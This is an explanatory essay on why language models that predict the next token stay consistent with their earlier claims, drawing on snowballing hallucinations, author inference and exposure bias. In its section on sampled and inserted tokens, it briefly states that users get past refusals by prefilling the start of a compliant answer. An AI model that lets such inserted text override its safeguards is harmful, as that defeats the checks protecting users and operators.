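# Why next-token prediction favors consistency with the text that precedes it

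## What consistency pressure is and how a next-token predictor writes

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from all the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT write their answers by repeating that prediction, so each prediction depends partly on what the assistant has already written. As a result, later statements tend to agree with earlier ones, even when the earlier ones are false. In 2023, researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it is not and gave the factorization 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it does not.

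In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) called this pattern snowballing, meaning that an early error leads a model to further errors it would not otherwise make. Hallucinations, or fluent false statements, are usually explained by missing knowledge. Missing knowledge does not explain the false factorisation, since GPT-4 could reject it when it was presented on its own.

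### The snowballing study

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, designed so that a wrong answer commits the model to a specific claim that someone can check. In the first set, the model is asked whether a number is prime. The numbers are all random primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so a model that answers no has to produce false factors to justify that answer. In the second, it is asked whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college. None did, so a model that answers yes has to name a senator who doesn't fit. In the third, the prompt lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, and the model is asked whether some series of flights leads from one city to another. No such series exists, so a model that answers yes has to invent a flight that is not on the list.

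The model answers first and reasons afterwards, although nothing in these prompts tells it to. Zhang and colleagues point out that people usually open a reply to a yes/no question with the yes or the no, and that models do the same. The first word of the reply was Yes or No in 95.67% of cases for GPT-4 and 98.40% for GPT-3.5, while LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, often committed to an answer within the first few words. They argue that this leads to errors because the problems take several steps in sequence, and the model has only one pass of computation before its first word. A result from complexity theory implies, under standard conjectures, that a transformer (the network design behind these models) cannot test primality or trace a route through a graph in a single pass once the number or the graph is large enough. The result does not cover the senator questions, for which they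 argue only that finding a person who meets two conditions should take more than one step. In all three sets of questions, the model has to guess, and the guess then stays in the text.

The researchers ran the models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. They extracted the false claim from the justification that came with each wrong answer and asked the same model in a new session whether the claim was true. They counted a snowballed error only if the model rejected the claim. GPT-4, for example, confirmed the false claim that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College, so they did not count that error as snowballed. The table shows how many of each model's wrong answers were snowballed errors.

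| Model | Flights | Primes | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 396 of 410 | 125 of 339 | 98 of 153 |
| GPT-4 | 417 of 442 | 346 of 374 | 323 of 435 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 474 of 487 | 215 of 248 | 257 of 265 |

Zhang and colleagues reported that, averaged over the three sets, GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its false claims, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA2-70B-chat 94%. But GPT-3.5 rejected only a little more than a third of its own false factors, so ignorance is enough to explain most of its errors about primes. The correct answer to every question about a false factor is also No, so a model that tended to answer No would pass without doing any division. GPT-3.5's poor score on those questions suggests that not all the models had this tendency.

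GPT-4 showed consistency pressure when asked whether there was a senator from New Hampshire whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. It answered yes and named John P. Hale. It then wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827, the college it gave when asked about him separately, and later attended Pennsylvania's law school. The law school claim makes the reply consistent with its opening yes.

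Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the effect. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable words more likely to be chosen, lowered GPT-4's average error rate only from 83.4% to 81.7% at the highest setting. Beam search keeps several candidate texts going at once, so it could in principle abandon a bad opening. The researchers could run it only on LLaMA2-70B-chat, where wrong answers fell from 248 to 176 on primes but rose from 265 to 365 on senators, with no change overall.

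Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped far more, cutting the average error rate to 3.9% for GPT-4 and from 60.1% to 9.4% for GPT-3.5, though LLaMA2-70B-chat did not improve at all. GPT-4 still made 58 errors, and 55 of them relied on a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. When the researchers put three problems into one question, error rates with the step-by-step prompt rose back to 56.9% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3.5, and the models again committed to answers too early. The prompt seems to help by delaying the model's answer. Once a false claim is in the text, it appears to influence what follows about as strongly as it does without the prompt.

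These models date from 2023, and their exact rates don't apply to current systems. Newer work suggests that the phenomenon persists in milder or different forms. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured long factual answers from the open Qwen3 models. An unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters. Hard topics alone would produce such runs, but the pattern held when he kept only answers that mixed both kinds of claim. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, models repeated a minority of their wrong first-turn references in later turns: 16 of 299 for GPT-5, 10 of 256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 34 of 166 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 repeated a larger share than the older GPT-5.

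A third study suggests that models don't always know better when they build on a wrong fact. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built on it, replaced the fact with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked afresh. These questions concerned obscure facts, whereas Zhang and colleagues had chosen claims that a model could check. Later text depends on earlier text in both studies, but the models defend claims they can recognise as false only in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

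### How a next-token predictor writes

Models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special markers from a fixed vocabulary. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025), a paper on keeping private data out of prompts, gives a typical formal definition of a language model as a deterministic algorithm that takes the prompt and the tokens output so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols, this is p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token xₜ given the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are all the text the model has as input, and together they make up the prefix.

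Training sets these probabilities. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the sum, over all positions in a very large body of text, of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty at that position is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. Sadi and colleagues point out that every term of the sum rewards agreement with the corpus, whether or not the text is true. This matters for the text after an error as much as for the error itself. Given a prefix that ends "9677 is not prime; it can be factored into", the objective favours whatever tends to follow such words in documents, which is a pair of numbers.

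To write a reply, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. Each draw discards information. Suppose the model gave No a probability of 60% and Yes 40% as the first word of its answer. If the program draws No, the prefix records that word but not how close the probabilities were. The model can recover that uncertainty only by recomputing it from the question.

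*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) contains an example that happens to suit the case of 9677. A person who wants to write down a large number followed by its prime factors can choose the primes first, multiply them on scratch paper, and write the product. A sampler with no memory apart from the text cannot do this. It has to write the number first and then find the factors from the number alone, which is possible only if factoring is easy. GPT-4 was in a worse position still, having announced a factorisation when it had none in hand and none existed. (Real systems do store intermediate results between steps to save time, but the text determines those results completely.)

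A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues documents of any kind and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, either through example answers or through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a score for each reply. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, note that post-training typically adjusts only the outputs of the Assistant, the character whose turns the model writes.

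The model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens. A chat template, a fixed format that the developer chooses, puts a marker called a role label before each turn to show whether the user, the Assistant or an outside tool produced it. Role labels are tokens like the rest of the prefix, and the model has learned from post-training what usually follows them.

### Sampled and inserted tokens

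In ordinary decoding, GPT-4's input is the same whether the model generated the token "No" after the question about 9677 or the researcher typed "No" into the Assistant's turn and asked the model to continue. The model is a deterministic function of its input, so it assigns the same probabilities to everything that can follow in both cases. Many developers allow this kind of insertion, called prefilling, and users exploit it to get past refusals by writing the first words of a compliant answer themselves.

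Post-trained models can in some sense recognise their own writing. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct replies that it and four other models had written to the same twenty prompts. The entropy of its predictions, meaning how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens, was clearly lower on its own text. The base version of the model showed no such gap. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was, given the model's own preceding predictions. A model can compute this for any text, so a token it would very probably have chosen looks like its own even if someone else wrote it.

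Anthropic's Claude models behave in a way that fits this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an out-of-place word into the Assistant's turn and asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. By default, the model said the word was an accident. When the researchers also inserted the matching concept into the model's internal activity at earlier positions, it said the word was intentional. The model judged the word by comparing it with what it had computed from the preceding text, and the researchers could reverse that judgment even though they had inserted the word in both cases.

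Any explanation of why a model stays consistent with its earlier claims must therefore be based on something in the prefix or computable from it: what the text says, which role label it carries, or how probable it was. The explanation cannot be that the model remembers making those claims.

### Defining consistency pressure

Consistency pressure is how much more a model tends to agree with earlier text when that text is in the prefix than when it is not. For an earlier claim c and a later statement s that agrees with it, one can measure the pressure as the log-odds of s with c in the prefix minus the log-odds of s with c removed. The definition applies whether or not c is true, so a model that keeps a correct first answer despite a misleading hint may be showing the same pressure. Snowballing is the case in which the pressure turns one error into several.

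By this standard, the snowballing study is imprecise. GPT-4 wrote "13 × 745" in an explanation but rejected the factor 13 when answering a direct yes/no question, so the two situations differ in more than the presence of the earlier No. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, comes closer by using the equivalence of sampled and inserted tokens. He inserts a Yes or a No in the model's own turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then measures its answer to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. Because his comparison has no condition without a first answer, it measures the difference between the effects of an earlier Yes and an earlier No, not the effect of either one alone.

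There are three competing explanations for the pressure toward consistency. On the author account, training documents are mostly coherent, so a good predictor infers an author from the preceding text and continues as that author, who stands by earlier claims. On the exposure-bias account, which Zhang and colleagues consider the likely explanation for snowballing, errors persist because training supplies the true preceding text at every step (teacher forcing) and never the model's own mistaken output. On the persona account, the model continues a character whose traits determine whether it defends a claim or takes it back.

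## Predicting an author who stands by earlier claims

People write the documents that language models are trained on, and a writer usually believes much the same things on the last page as on the first. Inferring from the first page what sort of person the writer is therefore makes the last page easier to predict, and training rewards better prediction. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models do infer an author from the prefix, though only in some contexts and only approximately.

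Knowing the author helps with prediction. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on the books of each of eight authors. Each copy predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The method also supported R. P. Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally published under L. Frank Baum's name. But style alone could produce these results, and the author account also requires that authors differ in what they believe and how often they are wrong.

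### Averaging over possible authors

Suppose that one author wrote each training document and that the author's beliefs did not change along the way. Let a be a kind of author, p(a) the share of documents that such authors wrote, and x the prefix. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an author of kind a wrote the prefix:

p(a | x) = p(a) · p(x | a) / Σ_b p(b) · p(x | b)

Here p(x | a) is the probability that an author of kind a would produce exactly this prefix, and the sum in the denominator runs over every kind of author b. Statisticians call p(a | x) the posterior. The best prediction for the next stretch of text, y, averages the authors' separate predictions and weights each one by the posterior:

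p(y | x) = Σ_a p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

This average is the predictive distribution. If a corpus came about in the way assumed here, p(y | x) is the frequency with which y follows x, and a model minimizes its average training penalty by matching those frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes matching the training distribution as the basic goal of statistical language modelling. A model that came close to that goal would behave as if it had inferred an author, even if nothing in its network resembled the sums above.

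An earlier claim changes the weights on different kinds of author, because some kinds are more likely than others to have made it. It also changes what each author is likely to write next, because people restate their claims, argue for them and draw conclusions from them. GPT-4's false factors for 9677 probably come more from this habit than from any change in the weights. If GPT-4 could not tell in a single pass whether 9677 is prime, its opening "No" was not evidence of a careless author, but authors of every kind tend to follow such a "No" with factors.

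### A worked example

A numerical example shows how the weights change. Suppose careful authors wrote 95% of the documents on some subject and, given the chance, make a certain kind of false claim 1% of the time. Mistaken authors wrote the other 5% and make such claims 90% of the time. Suppose also that each author's claims are independent of one another. The probability that a document's first claim is false is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0545, or about 5%.

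Suppose the first claim is false. Careful authors contribute 0.0095 of the 0.0545 probability of a false first claim, and mistaken authors contribute 0.045, so the posterior probability of a mistaken author is 0.045 / 0.0545, or 82.6%. The probability that the next related claim is also false is then 0.826 × 0.90 + 0.174 × 0.01, or 74.5%, up from about 5% before the first claim. In log-odds, the consistency pressure is 3.9. The table gives the same calculation for some other prefixes.

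| Claims in the prefix | Probability of a mistaken author | Probability that the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| One true | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| One false | 82.6% | 74.5% |
| One false, then one true | 32.4% | 29.8% |
| Two false | 99.8% | 89.8% |

The jump depends on the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones. A false claim is evidence of a mistaken author only if the model gives it a low probability under careful authors, which requires some knowledge of the subject. This is how the author account explains the oddest result of the snowballing study, that GPT-4 went on defending claims it could recognise as false. In a new session, the prefix contains no false claim, so careful authors get most of the weight in the average and the model answers correctly. After a false claim, the same knowledge makes a careful author less likely and further false claims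 more likely.

The obscure facts that Sadi and colleagues studied are different because their models almost never knew the right answer. A wrong fact should therefore have looked about as likely from a careful author as from a mistaken one, and should hardly have changed the weight the models gave to each. If the author account explains the later errors in that study, it must do so through authors who build on what they have already written.

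An ideal predictor would not add errors overall. If it wrote documents by sampling, 5.45% of its claims would be false at every position and the false ones would come in runs, as in the corpus. The account therefore explains why a false claim tends to be followed by others, but not why GPT-4 got most of the questions in the snowballing study wrong to begin with.

### How often an ideal predictor retracts

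Real authors sometimes take a claim back. Let r_a be the probability that an author of kind a, having made a false claim, retracts it in the next statement. The predictive distribution then gives a retraction the probability Σ_a p(a | x) · r_a. If every author retracts 2% of the time, an ideal predictor does too. If careful authors retract 10% of their false claims and mistaken authors 1%, the probability of a retraction after one false claim is 0.174 × 10% + 0.826 × 1%, or about 2.6%. This is close to the mistaken authors' rate because careful authors, who retract more often, are less likely to have made the false claim.

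A predictor that retracted claims more often than authors do would have a higher training loss. If retractions follow 2% of false claims and a model gives them a probability of 50%, its average loss at that point is about 0.6 nats higher than the ideal predictor's. Training therefore pushes the model's retraction rate down to the rate in the corpus. Whether the model could recognise the claim as false in another session matters only through its effect on the weights.

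The 2% applies to each statement, so the chance of a retraction grows with the length of the text. With a constant rate, an author who writes ten more statements has an 18% chance of taking the claim back in at least one of them. This describes a base model. Post-training can reward retractions directly, and then the rate in the corpus is no longer the target.

### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia in which each article has one author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict one another. The three types are equally common. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, but doesn't identify the author.

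Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary, called the hidden state, from each token to the next. Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A author and 33% with a B author, while the other 36% mixed the two sets as only an O author would. A linear classifier could predict the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the initial hidden state to the average state for A articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time and O-type statements the rest of the time.

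The 98% is about as high as it could be, under some assumptions. Andreas requires only that the two sets of statements differ, but suppose that they are large, equal in size and without overlap, and that each statement is one token. An O author then has a one in sixteen chance of writing five statements from the same set, which makes the article look like the work of an A or a B author. An ideal reader would make no other errors, so it would be wrong about one article in 48, an accuracy of 97.9%.

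A third of the encyclopedia contradicts itself, and so does about a third of what the network wrote. The training objective gave the network no preference for coherence as such, so it learned to be only as consistent as the authors it learned from. Training on only O articles would presumably have taught it no consistency at all.

Andreas imagines that a model has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample "sentient". Few people believe that rutabagas are sentient, but a plausible next sentence now depends on what else such a person would believe and what evidence they would offer. The model sampled the word by chance, without starting from a particular author, but it has to predict what follows just as it would if a sincere believer had written the word.

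These are toy results. Andreas built the encyclopedia to satisfy the assumption that each document has one author, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to infer an author when doing so improves its predictions, but not how much the same inference helps in predicting web text. Andreas also notes that people do not write random lists of facts, and that their beliefs are too complicated to write as lists of statements.

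### Hidden sources in richer text

Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings. A single unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted whether ratings were favourable or unfavourable with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held the unit at either extreme, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. The unit tracks only one attitude toward one product, which is a small part of an author's state of mind.

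More recent work has measured how closely a transformer comes to the ideal Bayesian calculation. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a model with about 2 billion parameters write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight possible values influenced its word choices. The variable kept each value for about twenty tokens at a time. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone and predicted the variable's current value from the transformer's internal activity. The predictions were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for chance and 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how each value altered the first model's word choices.

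Inferring this hidden variable takes nearly the same calculation as inferring an author, although the variable changed in the middle of documents. Jerpelea's ideal observer updates its probabilities with each new token and allows for the chance that the value has just changed. If that chance is zero, the update becomes the posterior for a single fixed author. Each token also gave only slight evidence, so a transformer can evidently combine faint clues about a hidden cause, though it loses much of the information.

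The worked example needs a model that treats one false statement as a sign of others. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out when training would reward this. Their artificial documents each contain two facts, such as a person's nationality and a country's capital. In some documents both facts are right, and in the rest random answers replace both. A model that infers from the first fact which sort of document it is reading predicts the second one better. With many possible answers, the reduction in loss approaches one bit per document when half the documents are false. If 5% were false, as in the worked example, it would be 0.29 bits.

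Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on documents of this kind, 99% of them true. The transformers learned the facts within about 1,000 batches, but they began to separate true documents from false ones only after about 7,500. At that point they also began to lower the probability of the correct second answer in the false documents.

The same researchers looked for the effect in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model that had never seen their artificial documents. They asked it to complete statements about which language a person speaks, after either true or false statements of the same type about other people. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. They also found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated true statements from false ones. Pushing the activity toward the true side tended to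 raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. These results fit the author account well, although the model might also continue a pattern of wrong answers without inferring anything about who wrote them.

A prefix can also affect how truthfully a model answers questions on unrelated subjects. Andreas cites a study by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time after a neutral prompt and 58% of the time after a prompt that attributed the answers to a thoughtful professor. After a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, they answered truthfully less than 20% of the time, even though the prompt did not touch on the subjects of the questions.

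Such transfer makes sense only if people who are wrong about one thing tend to be wrong about others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested this condition with invented arithmetic in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Each equation began with a token naming the agent who wrote it, and each operator had a correct and an incorrect reading, so one agent might add where another subtracted. Some agents were reliable on every operator and others on none. The researchers then showed the model new agents' work on three operators and tested it on a fourth. The model predicted correct answers from the reliable agents and incorrect answers from the unreliable ones.

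In another version, each of the original agents was right about a different pair of operators, so an agent's reliability on one operator was a poor guide to its reliability on the rest. The model then gave wrong answers on the fourth operator even for the most reliable new agent, because the most similar agent in its training data had been wrong there. Joshi and colleagues use "persona" to mean a cluster of similar agents, which is a group of authors and not the character of the persona account. They acknowledge that the agent's name made the task easier than in ordinary text, where a model has to work out the source.

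They also found that the model computed both the true and the false result, whichever agent it was continuing. A linear classifier recovered the true result from the model's internal activity just before the answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, well above its success with the result of an unrelated operation. So, at least in this small model, the right answer was still present in the internal activity when the model wrote as a mistaken author.

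It is harder to establish whether false claims cluster by author in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues report a count from 2,913 articles whose events annotators had labelled as true or false. About 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels don't measure whether an article's claims are accurate. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who produced them for *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. A "false" event therefore seems to be one that the article itself reports as not having happened, such as a cancelled meeting, and an accurate article can contain several. It is plausible that some authors are wrong far more often than others, but this count does not establish it.

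The account also applies to mistaken authors who do not sound mistaken, and training seems to do little to steer a model away from a consistent falsehood. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model with no preference would give each solution half the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct one 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%, a shortfall Krestnikov attributes to the false solutions being slightly shorter.

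In one exception, models did lean toward the truth when the false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Still, an author with a coherent set of false beliefs is about as easy to predict as a correct one. Once a prefix suggests such an author, the objective does little to push the model back toward the truth.

### Edited text and genre

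A model learns how often authors retract claims in print, which can be far less often than they change their minds. A journalist who notices a mistake in the second paragraph corrects that paragraph, and a student deletes a wrong line before handing in the essay, so the final text contains neither the mistake nor the correction. When a mistake does get through, it is usually because the author never noticed it, and the rest of the document continues as if the claim were true. A model trained on edited text therefore learns to predict that authors will stand by their earlier claims.

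Some kinds of text preserve corrections, such as errata and worked solutions where the writer may try a method, check the result and start again. Forum threads and debates contain a lot of disagreement, but much of it comes from a second person, and neither side has to give way. If a randomly chosen stranger made the next claim in the worked example, the probability of another falsehood would drop from about 75% back to about 5%, because the first writer's mistake is no evidence about the stranger. The drop would be smaller in real threads, which attract like-minded people.

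An ideal predictor infers both the author and the genre from the prefix, so it should retract a false claim less often in text that reads like an encyclopedia entry than in text that reads like a tutoring session. One could test this on a base model by placing the same false factorisation in both formats and counting how often the model retracts it. In a thread, corrections should come mostly where a new speaker begins. Exposure bias alone doesn't obviously explain such differences, so a clear result would support the author account.

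Nobody seems to have compared retraction rates across genres in a pretraining corpus. The nearest measurement comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), which used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, OpenWebMath and FineMath. The search looked for backtracking (explicitly abandoning an approach after finding an error) and verification (checking an intermediate result). Both were infrequent. One might expect people to show their checking in mathematics, so the rate in general web text may well be lower still, but the study did not measure it.

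The same study gives some evidence that a model's habits follow its training text. The researchers continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical documents. One version got documents rich in behaviours such as backtracking and checking, and another got documents with very little of them. After the same reinforcement learning, the first version used these behaviours throughout, while the second behaved much like the original model. The difference is in the direction the author account predicts, but the reinforcement learning makes it impossible to say how much the text alone contributed.

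### Models that contradict themselves

Language models also contradict themselves, sometimes within a few sentences. Andreas raises this objection on the first page of the paper. Given the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", the GPT-3 model of the time continued that grilled cheese had been her favourite food and that she always made it for the narrator as a child. An author with settled memories would not write this, so such passages should not occur if predictors work by continuing as a coherent author.

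Andreas replies that the models of 2022 only approximated the ideal, and that many of their errors make sense as failures to infer the author or to use what they had inferred. The training data doesn't label authors' beliefs, and earlier attempts to learn hidden structure, such as grammar, from unlabelled text often settled on the wrong structure. Even a few dozen labelled examples helped greatly in that case, so Andreas suggests annotating a small number of training documents with their authors' beliefs and goals. Andreas also notes that a person's beliefs and aims do not fit into the few thousand tokens a prefix could hold at the time, and that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot search through plans as a person can.

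The reply is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any output fits if consistency counts as successful inference and contradiction as failed inference. The length limit also matters less now that models can process far longer prefixes, and it can't explain the grilled cheese contradiction, which came one sentence later.

A better test of the account is how contradictions change as models improve. If they come from poor inference, they should become rarer in stronger models, and errors should cluster more tightly. Chakrabarti found that unsupported claims clustered more strongly in a larger Qwen3 model than in the smallest one, which fits the prediction about clustering, though a larger model may simply be better at using any part of the prefix.

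People contradict themselves in print, and many web pages join the words of several writers without marking where the writer changes. Like the network that reproduced the O authors, a perfect model of such text would contradict itself as often as the text does. Only contradictions beyond that rate are evidence against the author account, and counting them would require an estimate of how often documents in a training corpus contradict themselves.

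## Exposure bias from training on human-written prefixes

The author account describes an ideal predictor, and actual models fall short of it. The exposure-bias account attributes their persistent errors to a lack of practice in continuing their own text. The idea predates large language models, and researchers still disagree about how much exposure bias matters for text.

### Teacher forcing

Suppose a training document contains the exchange "Is 9677 prime? Yes, it is", and treat each word as one token. After the question, the model might give No a probability of 60% and Yes 40%. The document has Yes, so training makes Yes a little more probable. The next prediction starts from "Is 9677 prime? Yes", as in the document. No, which the model had rated more probable, never enters the prefix, so the model gets no practice continuing from it. This method, called teacher forcing, uses the true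 text as the prefix at every position, regardless of what the model would have written.

In use, the model continues from words it generated itself instead of words from a document. Six times out of ten, it wrongly answers "No" to "Is 9677 prime?" and has to continue from that answer. The training data may not contain this text, since only someone who made the same mistake would have written it.

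The worry that training on human-written prefixes leaves models unprepared for their own output comes from work in the mid-2010s on networks that generated a sentence from an input such as a foreign sentence or a picture. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called the problem exposure bias, because the training data exposes a model to human text and never to its own predictions. They argued that this makes generation brittle and that errors quickly accumulate. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how this might happen. One wrong word can put the network in a state very different from those it reached in training, which leads to more bad choices. Both groups proposed training partly on the model's own predictions.

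Teacher forcing follows from the decision to maximise the probability of the training documents, as Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation*. By the chain rule, a document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Maximising this probability therefore means scoring each token given the document's own earlier tokens.

Exposure bias must come from prefixes that are rare in the training text, and the model's own mistakes are a common source of these. The name suggests that it matters who wrote the prefix, but a sampled "No" and a typed "No" have the same effect on what follows. This explanation fully applies only to base models. Many current assistants have also gone through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on replies it wrote itself.

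### How errors could compound

The mathematics behind the account comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. A good driver seldom strays to the edge of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back from there. A program that copies the driver imperfectly will eventually reach the edge and may have learned nothing useful about what to do next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors can compound, and derived a bound on the total error that grows with the square of the task's length.

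The argument takes only a few steps. Let ε be the probability that the learner errs at a step when everything before it is correct, and suppose that after the first error every later step is wrong as well. Step t is then wrong if anything has gone wrong by that point, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. For small ε this is about tε. Adding it up over T steps gives

expected errors ≈ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2

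If an error at one step had no effect on the others, the expected number of errors would be εT, where ε is the probability of an error at each step and T is the number of steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1 errors, compared with about 5 if the first error caused an error at every later step.

Real learners may fall between these two cases. The table adds a middle case in which a learner that has gone off course has a one in ten chance of getting back on course at each step.

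| Steps | No effect on later steps | One in ten chance of recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.8 | 368 |

The last column uses the exact sum because the approximation overshoots once εT is no longer small, giving 500 errors for 1,000 steps. In the middle column, the total soon grows in proportion to length, at about ten times the rate for independent errors. Even a modest ability to recover therefore changes how errors grow with length, and the dispute about language models is largely about whether they have that ability.

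Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the general theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the learner errs at rate ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Quadratic growth can occur, as in an example they cite from Kääriäinen, where a sequence predictor makes T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2 mistakes on average. The same formula holds if each slip turns right answers into wrong ones until the next slip turns them back. With the numbers above, it gives 4.7 mistakes, close to the 4.9 for a learner that never recovers.

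Ross and colleagues also show that total error grows only linearly with the length of the task if the learner's error rate is low in the situations its own actions lead to, and if the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited loss. A driver, for example, can steer back to the middle of the track. For a writer, the equivalent is retracting the false claim, which people seldom do in print.

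### Measuring accumulation in text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether prefixes written by a model lead to worse text. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens that came either from the article or from the model itself, and had it write another 20. If exposure bias matters, the new text should be better after the human prefix, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

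Human prefixes improved automatic scores of quality and diversity by about 1% at most, and the gain didn't grow with prefix length. He and colleagues also compared the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. Because the true probabilities for human text are unknown, they used one trained model in place of human writers and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's predictions were at most about 3% further from the true probabilities on its own prefixes than on the larger model's, and this gap didn't grow with prefix length either.

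Crowd workers also rated the new text from 0 to 5. With a 60-token prefix, quality averaged 3.61 when the prefix was human-written and 3.59 when the model had written it. Ratings of how well the new text fit the prefix averaged 3.93 and 3.80. The gap in fit was similar at every prefix length, and some of it probably reflects the model's worse prefix rather than the continuation.

The same researchers also tested damaged prefixes. Shuffling the words of a human prefix lowered the automatic quality score by roughly 6% to 10%, and so did replacing 30% of its tokens with random ones. But after a shuffled prefix, the drop shrank as the model wrote more text of its own before scoring began. The researchers call this self-recovery and suggest that it stops errors from accumulating.

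The recovery they measured was in fluency. In one example, the model continued an article about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam from a prefix it had generated itself. It wrote in good English that Headlam flew large numbers of Mitsubishi Zeros, a Japanese fighter, in the weeks after the war. The automatic scores compare word sequences with those in real articles, and the workers judged how grammatical, informative and logical a passage was without checking the facts. A model could score well on all these measures while defending a false claim. He and colleagues also note that a model that ignored the prefix entirely would pass their test, since no prefix could harm it.

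Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They showed that teacher forcing is equivalent to the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the program just predicts the expert's recorded actions. Here the prefix is the situation and the next token is the action. The theorem from imitation learning therefore applies, and the total error over T tokens should lie between Tε and T²ε.

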